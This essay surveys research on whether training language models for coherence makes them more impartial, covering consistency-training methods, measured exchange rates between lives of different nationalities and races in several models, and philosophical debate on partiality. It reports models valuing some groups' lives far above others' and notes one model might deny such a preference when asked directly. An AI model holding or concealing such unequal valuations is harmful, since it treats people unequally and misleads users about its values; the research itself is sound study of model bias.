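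Qiu and colleagues show that maximising coherence is the same as finding the set of answers with the shortest description. In the most efficient code, a set of answers with probability p takes about −log₂ p binary digits, so the impartial pair takes 1.74 and each partial pair takes 2.51. This kind of coherence therefore favours simplicity, as does the formal model of reflective equilibrium. But the prior determines what counts as simple. A model trained mostly on family sagas might need fewer digits to describe "family first" than "everyone counts equally".

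Qiu and colleagues accept that the prior matters this much. They answer the worry that their method could settle on any coherent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory, by saying that pretraining has already made most falsehoods improbable. They prove that the prior closest to the process that generated the data gives the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy. If the data are human moral judgments, that prior reproduces human favouritism too. They also suggest choosing a different prior to promote a different quality, for instance using a safety-trained model to discourage deception. A developer could presumably promote partiality or impartiality in the same way.

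Qiu and colleagues offer moral progress as an example of coherence at work. They say the defence of slavery failed because it was inconsistent with new ideas such as universal human rights. But a defender of slavery could have restored consistency by rejecting universal rights. That response was unacceptable because people were confident in the rights themselves, and in the paper's terms that confidence would have to come from the prior.

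One of their experiments shows how a mixture of answers can turn into a single style. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku twelve science questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job. The model then rewrote its answers in light of its other answers for 2,048 rounds. The science answers drifted toward the emotional ones, which changed little. By the end, the model's answer about photosynthesis included the phrase "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming".

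The model settled on the less common kind of answer, so this process doesn't always favor the majority. A model that gives both partial and impartial answers might also settle on one kind, and we couldn't predict which by counting them. But the experiment measured style instead of values, and Qiu and colleagues describe the setup as lightly cherry-picked. Two other setups gave similar but less consistent results.

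### Penalising violations of the axioms

ICM and related methods reward answers that are predictable under a prior model. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) proposes penalties that don't depend on such a model. The proposal starts from theorems showing that a set of choices satisfies certain axioms if and only if some well-defined beliefs or preferences could have produced it. A developer could generate artificial choice problems, collect a model's answers, measure how far they violate the axioms and train the model to reduce the violations.

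The first penalty, which applies to probabilities, is the largest profit per dollar staked that someone could guarantee by betting against the model. A model that was 51% sure of a claim and 51% sure of its denial, like the person in the Dutch book example, would have a penalty of 0.01. The penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to one.

The second penalty applies to choices within a budget, like those in Andreoni and Miller's experiment on sharing money. Suppose a model has 12 tokens to spend on medicine for two equally needy towns, A and B. In the first round, a dose costs 1 token in A and 2 in B. In the second round, the prices switch.

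| Model | Doses in round 1 | Doses in round 2 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 2 for A, 5 for B | 5 for A, 2 for B | 0.25 |
| Equal doses | 4 for A, 4 for B | 4 for A, 4 for B | 0 |
| Only A matters | 12 for A | 6 for A | 0 |
| Only B matters | 6 for B | 12 for B | 0 |

In each round, the inconsistent model spends all 12 tokens on one combination, although the combination it chose in the other round would have cost only 9. Its choices therefore imply that it prefers each combination to the other. The contradiction would disappear if we counted a combination as affordable only when it cost less than 75% (9/12) of the budget, so the penalty is the remaining 25%.

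Training could bring this penalty to zero by making the model treat the towns equally or ignore one of them. Andrews acknowledges that a model that satisfies all the axioms has well-defined beliefs and values, but that both "could be terrible", so developers would still need other ways to judge and train it.

A third penalty applies to beliefs and preferences together. The model divides money among assets that pay out in different circumstances, and the penalty is zero if a single set of probabilities and a single utility function explain all its choices. This version covers only amounts of money, so it would not by itself show how the model weighs one person's life against another's.

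These penalties would also apply if a model changed its choices when someone reworded a problem, as the father changed his when the doctor's phrasing changed.

Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that role. This leaves room for agent-relative partiality, because a model could favour French patients when it advises a French minister and Kenyan patients when it advises a Kenyan one, without penalty. If a developer instead compared answers across the two roles, the model would appear to contradict itself. It could remove that contradiction by treating both nationalities equally or by favouring the French in both roles. The second would turn agent-relative partiality into fixed-group partiality.

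*Revealed Rationality* is a proposal and reports no training run. It cites several studies in which training made models more coherent, including one by Kim and colleagues (2026) that fine-tuned models to reduce inconsistencies in their predictions. But we would learn little from training on forecasts about how consistency training affects a preference for one's own family.

### When narrow ethical training spreads

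Fine-tuning on a narrow set of answers can also change a model's views on unrelated subjects. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, call this emergent alignment when it makes a model safer in general. They propose that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning makes it act more like one of them. If the model adopts that character's opinions together, it might become more impartial because the character is impartial, rather than because training removed the model's contradictions.

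The researchers started with a version of Mistral 7B that they had trained only to be helpful. They wrote four constitutions, based on consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics and the view that AI should be subordinate to humans. Following the Constitutional AI method, they had another model revise answers to harmful requests, such as how to ruin a co-worker's reputation, to fit each constitution. They then fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral on 500 revised answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. For each narrow version, the harmful requests covered only one topic, either harassment or illegal acts.

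The original model gave harmful answers to 92.1% of requests on a general safety test. The eight narrow versions did so for between 9.5% and 35.8% of requests. The improvement extended to subjects filtered out of the training data. For example, the deontological version trained on illegal requests spread misinformation in 15.2% of cases, down from 90.7%.

They also asked the models whether they would endorse 360 statements about ethics. The table gives the share of answers that supported each view, for the original model and for two versions trained on harassment requests:

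| View | Original model | Consequentialist version | Deontological version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 61% | 84% | 35% |
| Deontology | 63% | 32% | 96% |

Both versions had learned to refuse the same harassment requests, but for different reasons, and those reasons carried over to general questions about ethics. The effect depended on the subject of the training data. When trained on illegal requests instead, the consequentialist version had a much less distinctive profile, supporting utilitarianism 75% of the time and deontology 56%.

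The constitutions differ on partiality. The consequentialist one generally gives everyone's welfare equal consideration. Under the deontological one, duties to one's own children hold even when someone else could achieve a better overall result. The virtue ethics one forbids favouritism in the assistant's dealings with people. We might therefore expect the consequentialist version to give the antibiotic to the dying stranger more readily than the deontological version.

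But the 360 statements fall into four categories (utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics and deference to authority), none of which measures partiality, or how much a persona favours some people over others. A utilitarian model could still let parents put their own children first, for the impartial reasons that Hooker gives, and a deontologist can believe in strict moral rules without believing in special duties to family.

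Even if a later test found a difference, the constitutions themselves or the opinions of consequentialists in the pretraining text could have caused it, so consistency would not be the obvious explanation.

### An experiment with and without the consistency term

Researchers could use these methods to test the effect of consistency more directly. They could train copies of the same model on one set of partial judgments, with and without a consistency term, and compare the resulting exchange rates. The judgments should contain some contradictions for the term to remove. For example, the value placed on a child might range from two to four strangers, depending on the wording of the question.

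Andrews's penalties and ICM's predictability score should go into separate versions, because they work differently. The predictability versions should also use two priors, one fine-tuned beforehand on partial writing and the other on impartial writing:

| Version | Training signal added to the partial judgments | Result that would be informative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Gives the exchange rate to compare with |
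| 2 | Penalty for violating the axioms | A rate closer to one would suggest that consistency itself reduces partiality |
| 3 | Predictability, scored by a partial prior | A rate closer to one would suggest an effect that doesn't depend on the prior's leanings |
| 4 | Predictability, scored by an impartial prior | A fall here but not in version 3 would point to the prior |

If version 2 settled on a ratio of about three strangers per child, training would have removed the contradictions but not the favouritism. If versions 3 and 4 moved in opposite directions, each would have inherited its prior's bias.

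The researchers would have to measure exchange rates carefully, because random answers can look like impartiality. Suppose a model values a child as much as three strangers but answers at random 40% of the time. It would then pick the child over one stranger 80% of the time. If training removed the randomness, the model would pick the child every time and seem more partial, although its exchange rate hadn't changed. Researchers could instead increase the number of strangers until the model chose them as often as the child. That would happen at three strangers both before and after training.

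Researchers would also need to know whether the model had come to value the stranger more or the child less. Suppose a model answering on behalf of a parent would spend up to $300,000 to save the parent's child and $100,000 to save a stranger. The exchange rate would fall from 3:1 to 1:1 if the stranger's value rose to $300,000 or if the child's fell to $100,000. Asking about money as well as lives would show which had happened. Repeating the questions on behalf of different parents would show whether the model still favoured each parent's own child or favoured the same child every time.

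## Are more coherent language models more impartial?

Some existing language models are much more coherent than others. If coherence reduces favouritism, the more coherent ones should tend to treat people more equally, but the best-known measurements give little sign of this. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models have more coherent preferences. It also found that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries far more than lives in others, even though its choices were highly coherent.

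### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika and colleagues put together 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. Each model answered each question 20 times, ten with the options in each order. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, the researchers asked about only a sample of about 9,000, concentrating on those that seemed close in value.

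They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which does much the same job as the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and treats every choice as a comparison between two random draws. The probability that the language model prefers x to y is

Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If x has an average utility 1 point higher than y, and each has a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84% of the time.

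If the choices are incoherent, no set of utilities will predict them well. Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities fitted to GPT-4o correctly predicted 92% of its choices on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50% for a simulated model that picked letters at random. Larger models also had fewer cycles like Mara's, and in the largest models the chance of finding a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes fell below 1%. For GPT-4o, that chance works out at about 2.5%, compared with about 33% for the random simulation.

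The value larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

Their preferences about time did not become more coherent in the same way. The researchers offered each model $1,000 now or a different amount in 1 to 60 months. As models grew, hyperbolic discounting fit their choices better, but exponential discounting did not. All the choices were between money now and money later, so the experiment didn't test whether the models would reverse their plans as a reward got closer, as hyperbolic discounters can. Still, models can evidently become more coherent in some ways but not others.

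### Exchange rates between lives

To compare lives, the researchers used outcomes in which different numbers of people benefited. For each country, they fitted a curve of the form

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of people and a and b are constants for that country. Suppose saving N people in Japan has a utility of ln N + 2.3, and saving N people in the United States has a utility of ln N. One Japanese life is then worth 2.3, and so are ten American lives, since ln 10 is about 2.3. The exchange rate is ten to one, which is roughly what Mazeika and colleagues found for GPT-4o. The model also valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. They note that it might deny having any such preference if someone asked it outright.

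The questions didn't mention a user or anyone's relatives, so GPT-4o's partiality looks like the fixed-group kind. Its choices, like the father's, fit a utility function that gives people unequal weight, so coherence doesn't guarantee impartiality in language models either.

Coherence could still make impartiality more likely. The ten-to-one rate comes from a single model, so we would need exchange rates for many models to check whether those of the more coherent models are closer to one-to-one. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities became more similar to one another, which they attribute to overlapping training data. But models can become more similar without becoming more impartial.

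### Rewording the question

The size of the gaps depends heavily on how researchers ask. A critic who reran the experiment with the released code suspected that GPT-4o was treating the options as two pieces of news, and choosing the more welcome one, without assuming that the people in the other option would die. The critic therefore rewrote the options to say who would be saved and who would die in each case. The table shows the value of one life before and after the change, with Japanese lives as the unit for nationality and atheist lives as the unit for religion:

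| Group | Original wording | Wording that says who dies |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Japanese | 1 | 1 |
| American | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslim | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Atheist | 1 | 1 |
| Christian | 0.17 | 0.73 |

With the new wording, the value of one Nigerian life fell from almost 12 American lives to two, but the order of the groups stayed the same.

The critic used malaria to show why the difference between hearing news and rescuing someone matters. If we hear that a Nigerian has recovered from malaria, the news is simply good. If we hear the same about an American who has never travelled, we also learn that someone caught malaria in a country where it is rare, which might mean an outbreak. Someone who values both lives equally could still prefer the first piece of news. Mantas Mazeika, the paper's first author, replied that the questions referred only to "terminal illness", which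 exists everywhere, and that adding the words "who would otherwise die" had made little difference to the results. But his reply doesn't explain why the gaps shrank so much when the options stated what happened to both groups.

GPT-4o's answers could be perfectly coherent within each wording, yet they imply that a Japanese life is worth 6.2 American lives under the original wording and 1.7 under the new one. As with the father whose weights changed with the doctor's phrasing, coherence doesn't determine which rate to keep. The new wording made GPT-4o look more impartial by clarifying the question, but its answers to the two versions still disagree.

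### When neutrality is an artefact

Forced choices are also a problem because a model that considers two options equally good still has to pick one. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option in 2025, GPT-4o valued lives equally, which suggests that some of the apparent favouritism came from the format. But a neutral answer is a sign of equal concern only when both options save the same number of lives. A model that is also neutral between saving one foreigner and saving ten compatriots isn't counting everyone's life equally, and may be declining to choose.

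Without a neutral option, some models always give the same letter when they have no strong preference. In an example from Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" whichever option came first. When they raised the money to $10,000 or lowered it to $1,000, it made a definite choice. They conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference. They therefore average over both orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split. They found that this made the fitted utilities more accurate.

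Won, Jang and Kim (2026) warn in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* that the same averaging can make a model look neutral when it has not engaged with the question. They compare such a model to a student who ticks the first box on every exam question. If the examiner reverses the options on half the papers, the student appears to favour each side half the time.

Won and colleagues gave nine models 18 dilemmas in which no rule forced either answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, used through a restricted client, mostly chose the same letter on all 18, whichever order the options were in. When allowed to reason, it did so on only four. Claude Opus 4.8 did so on 11 dilemmas through a subscription tool, seven through a direct connection, and four through a direct connection with reasoning turned on. Without reasoning, its choices were much more one-sided through the direct connection than through the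 subscription tool. The researchers don't regard the answers with reasoning as the model's true values, but they think the earlier neutral scores were uninterpretable.

A model that weighs lives equally, rather than always answering with the same letter, should choose to save two people over one, whatever their nationalities and whichever option is listed first.

### Newer models

In October 2025, a blogger used a similar method to measure exchange rates in newer models. The results varied widely:

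- Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving a white person at about an eighth as much as saving a Black person, and an eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian person.
- GPT-5 treated most racial groups almost equally, but valued white people at about a twentieth as much as the others.
- GPT-5 Mini valued one woman as much as 4.35 men.
- Grok 4 Fast was the only model that treated people roughly equally across both race and sex.

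Rewording the questions might shrink these gaps too. Without coherence scores for the same models, we can't tell whether Grok 4 Fast was more coherent than the others. The blogger thought its developer, xAI, had probably trained it to be egalitarian on purpose, in which case its impartiality came from that choice.

Claude Haiku 4.5 showed particularly clear incoherent favouritism. Among categories related to immigration, it ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest, at more than 40 times the value of native-born Americans, and "illegal aliens" second from the bottom. The two labels refer to largely the same people, so the model was responding to the wording and not just to who would be saved.

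Haiku could remove this contradiction by giving both labels the same value. The higher of its two current values would leave it strongly favouring immigrants, and the lower would leave it favouring the native-born.

### Does coherence come from size or from reasoning?

A utility function that fits a fixed set of choices may fail when the options change slightly. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. For each outcome, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write a "value ladder" of seven versions, three worse than the original and three better. They used GPT-5.5 to check that each step was an improvement, and kept 100 ladders.

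They then compared every version with the same 30 unrelated outcomes. If a model prefers an outcome to a ceramic mug, it should prefer an improved version of that outcome to the mug as well. The researchers recorded how often the model chose each version and counted a comparison as coherent if this rate never fell between one step and the next. With 100 ladders and 30 unrelated outcomes, each model had 3,000 chances to pass. The pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4 were:

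| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning improved every model's score, but size had no consistent effect. With reasoning, the smallest model scored higher than both larger models did without it. The middle model scored higher than the largest both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent than the larger one.

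This doesn't directly contradict the finding that coherence grows with scale. *Utility Engineering* compared models ranging from very small ones to GPT-4o, whereas the three versions of GPT-5.4 are all fairly capable. The new test is also stricter, because a model fails if its rates dip even slightly at one step. But the test is too lenient on a model that always answers "A", which would choose every version half the time and pass with a flat line. To deal with such problems, the researchers also measured whether the rates tended to rise from step to step.

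A model could pass this test and still be partial, like the father who counts his child three times. The researchers also left out outcomes they could strengthen only by increasing a quantity, so their ladders don't give exchange rates between numbers of lives.

Reasoning may also make exchange rates more equal. In his reply to the critic, Mazeika said that letting models reason brought the rates "much closer to 1", and that the team planned to add these results to the paper. He compared this to how people's considered judgments differ from their quick reactions. The main experiments in the conference version of *Utility Engineering* still ask for a single letter. If reasoning makes models choose more coherently and value lives more equally, coherence and impartiality will rise together. But the improvement in coherence was found in GPT-5.4, while Mazeika was describing the models in his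 own study, so nobody yet knows whether reasoning removed contradictions and reduced favouritism on the same questions.

### Preferences that change with the task

People rarely ask a model to choose between "A" and "B" with no context. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make such choices during ordinary tasks: writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In a fifth condition, the models received only the question. The models could reason briefly before answering, and made more than 1.2 million choices in total.

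In one experiment, the models compared 50 outcomes. They ranked the outcomes in broadly the same order across tasks, but the median shift in the exchange rates between outcomes was a factor of 2.47. Suppose a model values one life in country A as much as two in country B when it writes a news article. A shift of that size could raise the rate to about 4.9 or lower it to about 0.8 when the model writes a Reddit post, and at 0.8 it would value a life in country B more than one in country A.

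In the other experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Some traits were factual, such as life expectancy, and others were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes". On matters of taste, the gap between the average ranks of richer and poorer countries (the "Global North" and "Global South") moved by 1.9 places on average as the task changed. Compared with its own average, each of the five models ranked poorer countries higher when writing a video script and richer countries higher when answering the bare question. An audit that uses only bare questions could therefore exaggerate how much a model favours rich countries in everyday use.

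Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least. Claude's country choices differed significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between tasks, compared with 15 of 60 for Llama. So the more capable model was less consistent across tasks, although larger models had more consistent preferences in *Utility Engineering*.

The exchange rates are better evidence about partiality than how much a model likes a country's atmosphere, because someone can like the atmosphere without giving the country's people's interests more weight. For example, someone can find Brazil more fun than Switzerland and still save two Swiss people before one Brazilian. The exchange rates also show that a model can favour a group by different amounts in different tasks.

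### Do these preferences guide behaviour?

A model could have coherent, unequal preferences on a questionnaire without acting on them elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first measured seven models' preferences over policies and over saving animals of different species and people of different religions and nationalities. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94% of held-out choices, so the preferences were highly coherent.

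The researchers then told the models that they were competing to produce the best essay, translation, grant proposal abstract or report on a technical failure. They said that if a model won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving people of a given nationality. The model had ranked that outcome near the top in half the cases and near the bottom in the other half. Other models judged the work without being told what was at stake.

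The judges preferred the work done for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could produce better work, since the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time when the researchers simply urged them to make an effort. When winning would fund something harmful, the judges preferred the models' work over work done with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time.

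This makes it less likely that a model treats its preference for one nationality as a general goal to pursue whenever it can. But a model that writes equally good essays for every cause could still recommend sending aid to its favoured country. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations. Favouritism in such advice could matter even if the model never worked harder for the people it favoured.

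### Judging friends and family

Exchange rates between nationalities are weak evidence about agent-relative partiality, because the questions don't involve anyone's friends or relatives. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) varied relationships directly. In its scenarios, someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary, and the culprit is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness. The crimes have four levels of severity. The researchers gave 1,296 prompts to six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini, and asked three questions: is it right to report the crime, do people report it, and do you report it?

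When asked what was right, the models chose reporting at a median rate above 90%, and closeness had a negligible effect. They predicted that people would report much less often, and these predictions depended heavily on both closeness and severity. For example, when a witness's best friend had broken into a home, o3-mini answered that reporting was right because personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the duty to act, but predicted that loyalty would keep people from reporting the friend. The models' answers for themselves mostly matched their judgments of what was right rather than their predictions about people.

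"Reporting a friend is right" and "most people wouldn't report a friend" can both be true, so the models haven't contradicted themselves, although the researchers call the difference between the three kinds of answer an inconsistency. Removing contradictions is therefore unlikely to explain the models' impartiality here. The result does show that they have learned a good deal about human loyalty without adopting it in their own answers.

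The questions may also have hidden some partiality. A "yes" to whether it is right to report a brother doesn't show whether the model would also treat staying silent as permissible. And if a model recommends reporting almost every crime, its answers can't vary much with how close the offender is to the person deciding. Partiality might still appear in other decisions. For example, a parent who would report her son for burglary might still give him, rather than a stranger, the last dose of an antibiotic.

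Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenarios, and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. The models gave less weight than people did to loyalty, authority and purity, and more to harm, fairness and liberty. The difference was largest for loyalty. For almost every developer, larger and more capable models were further from the human average.

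This is the best evidence here that models become less partial as they become more capable. But many kinds of disloyalty have little to do with favouring one's family. In one scenario, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Someone who sees nothing wrong with that may still be devoted to her children. Kirgis also suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train models to value. If so, the models may have learned to be honest rather than to care about everyone equally.

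In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum, many about families, along with 51,776 human judgments. In one, a parent of two could afford to pay for a brother's graduate school but didn't want to. Some commenters thought family should come first, while others thought the parent owed more to the children. Both sides appealed to family ties, so neither offered much support for equal concern for everyone.

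The models drew on fewer values than people did when explaining their judgments. The models' ten most common values accounted for 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% for models and 5.5% for people. Applying a few values to many cases looks systematic, but those values needn't be impartial. Respect for people's autonomy, for example, could easily support the parent's decision to keep the money for the children.

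### Impartial beneficence and group discussion

Psychologists have a more direct measure of impartial moral views, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which Guy Kahane, Jim Everett and colleagues published in 2018. People rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with nine statements. Four concern instrumental harm, which means harming some people to help a greater number. The other five concern impartial beneficence, the duty to promote everyone's welfare even at great personal sacrifice. One of these says that we should care equally about everyone on the planet and not favour people close to us, and another says that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it.

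*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2024) tested 15 language models on statements from the scale. Most of the models leaned toward impartial beneficence and rejected instrumental harm. A strict utilitarian would accept both, but someone can reject instrumental harm and still have equal concern for everyone, as in the Transplant dilemma.

A high average for impartial beneficence doesn't rule out favouritism. Suppose a model rates four of the statements 7 but gives a 1 to the one about not favouring people close to us. Its average is (4 × 7 + 1) / 5 = 5.8, well above the midpoint of 4. By those ratings, people should make great sacrifices for others but may still put their own families first. Researchers who want to measure partiality should therefore look at the statement about favouritism separately.

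Discussion between models can also change their judgments. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compared the answers six models gave alone with those they gave after talking in pairs or threes. In dilemmas about directly harming one person to help others, all six models found the harm more acceptable after discussion. Some had become more impartial, while others had become less sensitive to moral rules. A group that agrees isn't necessarily more coherent, since its members may just have persuaded one another. Being more willing to harm one stranger to help several is also different from caring less about one's own family.

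Pooling the models' answers without any discussion, by contrast, brought them slightly closer to ordinary human opinion, including whatever favouritism it contains. Russo and colleagues combined the separate votes of several models on each dilemma. The share of votes that approved of the behaviour differed from the human share by an average of 22 percentage points, compared with 25 for the best individual models.

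### Why these comparisons don't isolate coherence

Larger models have more coherent preferences in *Utility Engineering* and take loyalty less seriously in Kirgis's study. Greater coherence may not be why they take loyalty less seriously, because larger models also learn more from their training data, and their developers may train them differently afterwards. Either difference could affect both results. Kirgis found that models from the same developer tended to have similar moral profiles, as we would expect if later training shaped their views, but he says his study can't establish at which stage the differences arose.

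Comparing the same model with reasoning turned on and off is better, because the underlying model doesn't change. But reasoning does more than remove contradictions. Suppose a model asked to choose between a Nigerian and an American first writes that nationality shouldn't affect the value of a life. Applying that rule to every question would make its answers both more coherent and more impartial. A model that instead wrote "help your compatriots first" could become just as coherent while favouring its compatriots.

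We can sometimes tell the two explanations apart by where the exchange rate ends up. A model that only reconciled GPT-4o's two rates for Japanese and American lives, 6.2 and 1.7, would probably settle between them, at about 3.2 if it took the geometric mean. If reasoning moved the rate to 1, below both earlier rates, something other than reconciling them must have contributed.

Researchers could also test this by measuring each exchange rate under several wordings, with and without reasoning. If coherence is responsible, reasoning should move the rates toward 1 mainly where different wordings had produced different rates. If reasoning also equalised rates that had been, say, three to one under every wording, the model would have become more impartial without resolving a contradiction.

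Training can also change a model's values, but the published example doesn't separate the effect of coherence from other causes either. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the votes of simulated American citizens, whose profiles they drew from census data. The model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on new questions, and its political views became less one-sided. A diagram in the paper shows an American life and a Norwegian life becoming equal in value, but the reported results for this training cover only agreement with the simulated citizens and political bias. Even if the lives had become equal in value, the cause could have been the pooled votes rather than coherence. Voters who were all American could also have taught the model to favour Americans, while leaving its preferences just as coherent.

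## Would losing partiality be a correction or a mistake?

If training for coherence left a system caring no more about Mara's child than about a stranger, impartialists would say it had lost a bias. Partialists would say it was now overlooking real reasons, because being someone's mother matters morally in its own right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that each label covers many positions, and suggests that the deepest disagreement is about whether favouritism can ever be admirable without an impartial justification.

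### Favouritism as a bias

Impartialists can point out that people have given up other kinds of favouritism after thinking about them. Many people once assumed that their own race or sex deserved better treatment, and few would defend that view now. It probably seemed as obvious to them as it seems to Mara that her child comes first, so the strength of her conviction is poor evidence that it is justified. Evolution could also explain her conviction whether or not it is justified, though similar explanations cast doubt on beliefs that impartialists rely on. Impartialists can add that the stranger has at least as much to lose as her child does.

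Favouritism can also be unfair to the people it leaves out. Lange describes a society of three people who owe one another the same duties, until two of them become close. The third person loses in three ways. The other two spend on each other the extra kindness they might have shown him. When they can't help everyone, they help him last. And their new duties to each other sometimes override their duties to him. The two friends already have the benefit of the friendship, so favouritism gives more to the people who are already better off.

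One reply is that the friends owe each other more without owing the third person any less. That works if they have enough time and money for everyone, but if Mara has only one course of antibiotics, a stronger duty to her child can leave the stranger with none.

Partialists can also question the comparison with racism. In *The ethical credentials of partiality*, Cottingham argues that impartiality is neither sufficient nor necessary for respecting everyone. An impartial observer who wanted to maximise human welfare might decide to enslave or eliminate people he considered "low grade". But an ethics that begins with partial attachments can give people good reasons to develop habits of respect and concern for all. If Cottingham is right, people could reject slavery without concluding that parents should love all children equally.

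Partialists still have to explain why a parent may favour her daughter but not her race. Brogaard (2023) argues in *Moral Partiality and Duties of Love* that only loving relationships create special duties. Most compatriots have never met, so on this view nationality alone would not create such duties. If so, a system that stopped favouring the French would have corrected a mistake, but it would be wrong to stop recognising Mara's duty to her child.

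### One thought too many

The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a man who can rescue only one of two people, one of whom is his wife. An impartial theory might allow him to save her because everyone may save their own spouse in such a situation. Williams replied that a man who needed this justification would have "one thought too many", since it should be enough for him that she is his wife.

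Michael Stocker made a related point in a 1976 paper on modern ethical theories. Suppose a friend visits you in hospital. You are delighted until he explains that he came because he thought it was his duty. The visit is the same, but you wanted him to come because he cared about you. Stocker concluded that some theories separate the reasons that justify an action from the motives a good friend would have.

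Impartialists can accept both examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Peter Railton's "sophisticated" consequentialist, who wants the best overall outcome but seldom thinks about it when making decisions. He visits his friend out of affection, and would change his habits only if they did more harm than good. Partialists answer that if affection is the right motive, we can probably infer from it what justifies the visit. Lange thinks this debate has reached an impasse, because impartialists deny that an action's motive has to match its justification. The examples are good evidence about how a husband or friend should think, but weaker evidence about why his action is right.

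### Projects, relationships or the person loved

Partialists disagree about what gives Mara a reason to favour her child. Williams argued that some commitments, which he called ground projects, are part of who a person is and give her life meaning. If morality made Mara abandon hers, she might have no reason to go on living, let alone to be moral. This explains why she *may* put her child first, but not why she *must*. A mother who loses interest in raising her child wrongs the child, whereas someone who gives up playing the drums wrongs nobody. Defenders of the projects view reply that some projects are shared, and that people can have duties to those who share them.

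A second account appeals to the relationship itself. Niko Kolodny and Samuel Scheffler argue that relationships are valuable for their own sake, and that valuing one involves seeing special reasons to help the other person. The usual objection is that Mara, sitting at her child's bedside, thinks about the child, not their relationship. Kolodny answers that someone can value a relationship while keeping her attention on the person.

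In *Partiality* (2013), Keller rejects both accounts in favour of the individuals view, on which Mara's reasons come from facts about her child, such as how ill the child is. The relationship is a background condition that makes those facts count as reasons for Mara in particular. Richard Yetter Chappell's argument for levelling up begins with the good qualities we see in people we love. Keller could resist it because, on his view, a stranger might have all the same qualities without giving Mara the same reasons.

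Keller mainly argues that this is how caring for someone feels, and he thinks it would be depressing if we were systematically wrong about our reasons. Metapsychology's *Partiality*, a hostile review of the book, says he uses this experience to override every objection. Lange reports a different worry, that the view explains too much. If a stranger's illness gives Mara no reason to help because they have no relationship, the stranger has no claim on her at all. But partialists usually want to say the stranger has a claim and the child has a stronger one.

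Diane Jeske defends a version of the relationship view. She thinks an intimate relationship gives us reasons directly, without our having to derive them from its value or anything else. But in *The scope and limits of partiality* (2024), she adds that we have equally fundamental reasons to care for people in need, whether or not we know them. So the reasons that come from intimacy are not enough to justify the way people actually favour their families. A system that made Mara somewhat less partial could therefore be correcting her even if Jeske's kind of partialism is true.

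*Rationality and Moral Theory*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of an earlier book by Jeske, finds a tension in her argument. She first defends a theory because it fits common-sense judgments, but later rejects some common-sense judgments because they don't survive scrutiny. Anyone who uses reflective equilibrium has to do both, so they need a way to decide which judgments to keep.

### Impartial reasons for partial conduct

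Many philosophers take the middle view that equal concern for everyone justifies a good deal of favouritism. Hooker defends rule consequentialism, which tells people to follow the rules that would do the most good if they were generally accepted. He thinks those rules would let people favour their families with their own time and money. If he always raised money for the poorest people instead of seeing his friends, he might do more good each time, but he would soon have no friends.

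Jackson's (1991) *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* offers a different impartial justification for partiality. Jackson argues that we should do what is likely to have good results, and that we can predict results better for a small group of people we know well. So a person who cares equally about everyone may still do best by concentrating on her family and friends.

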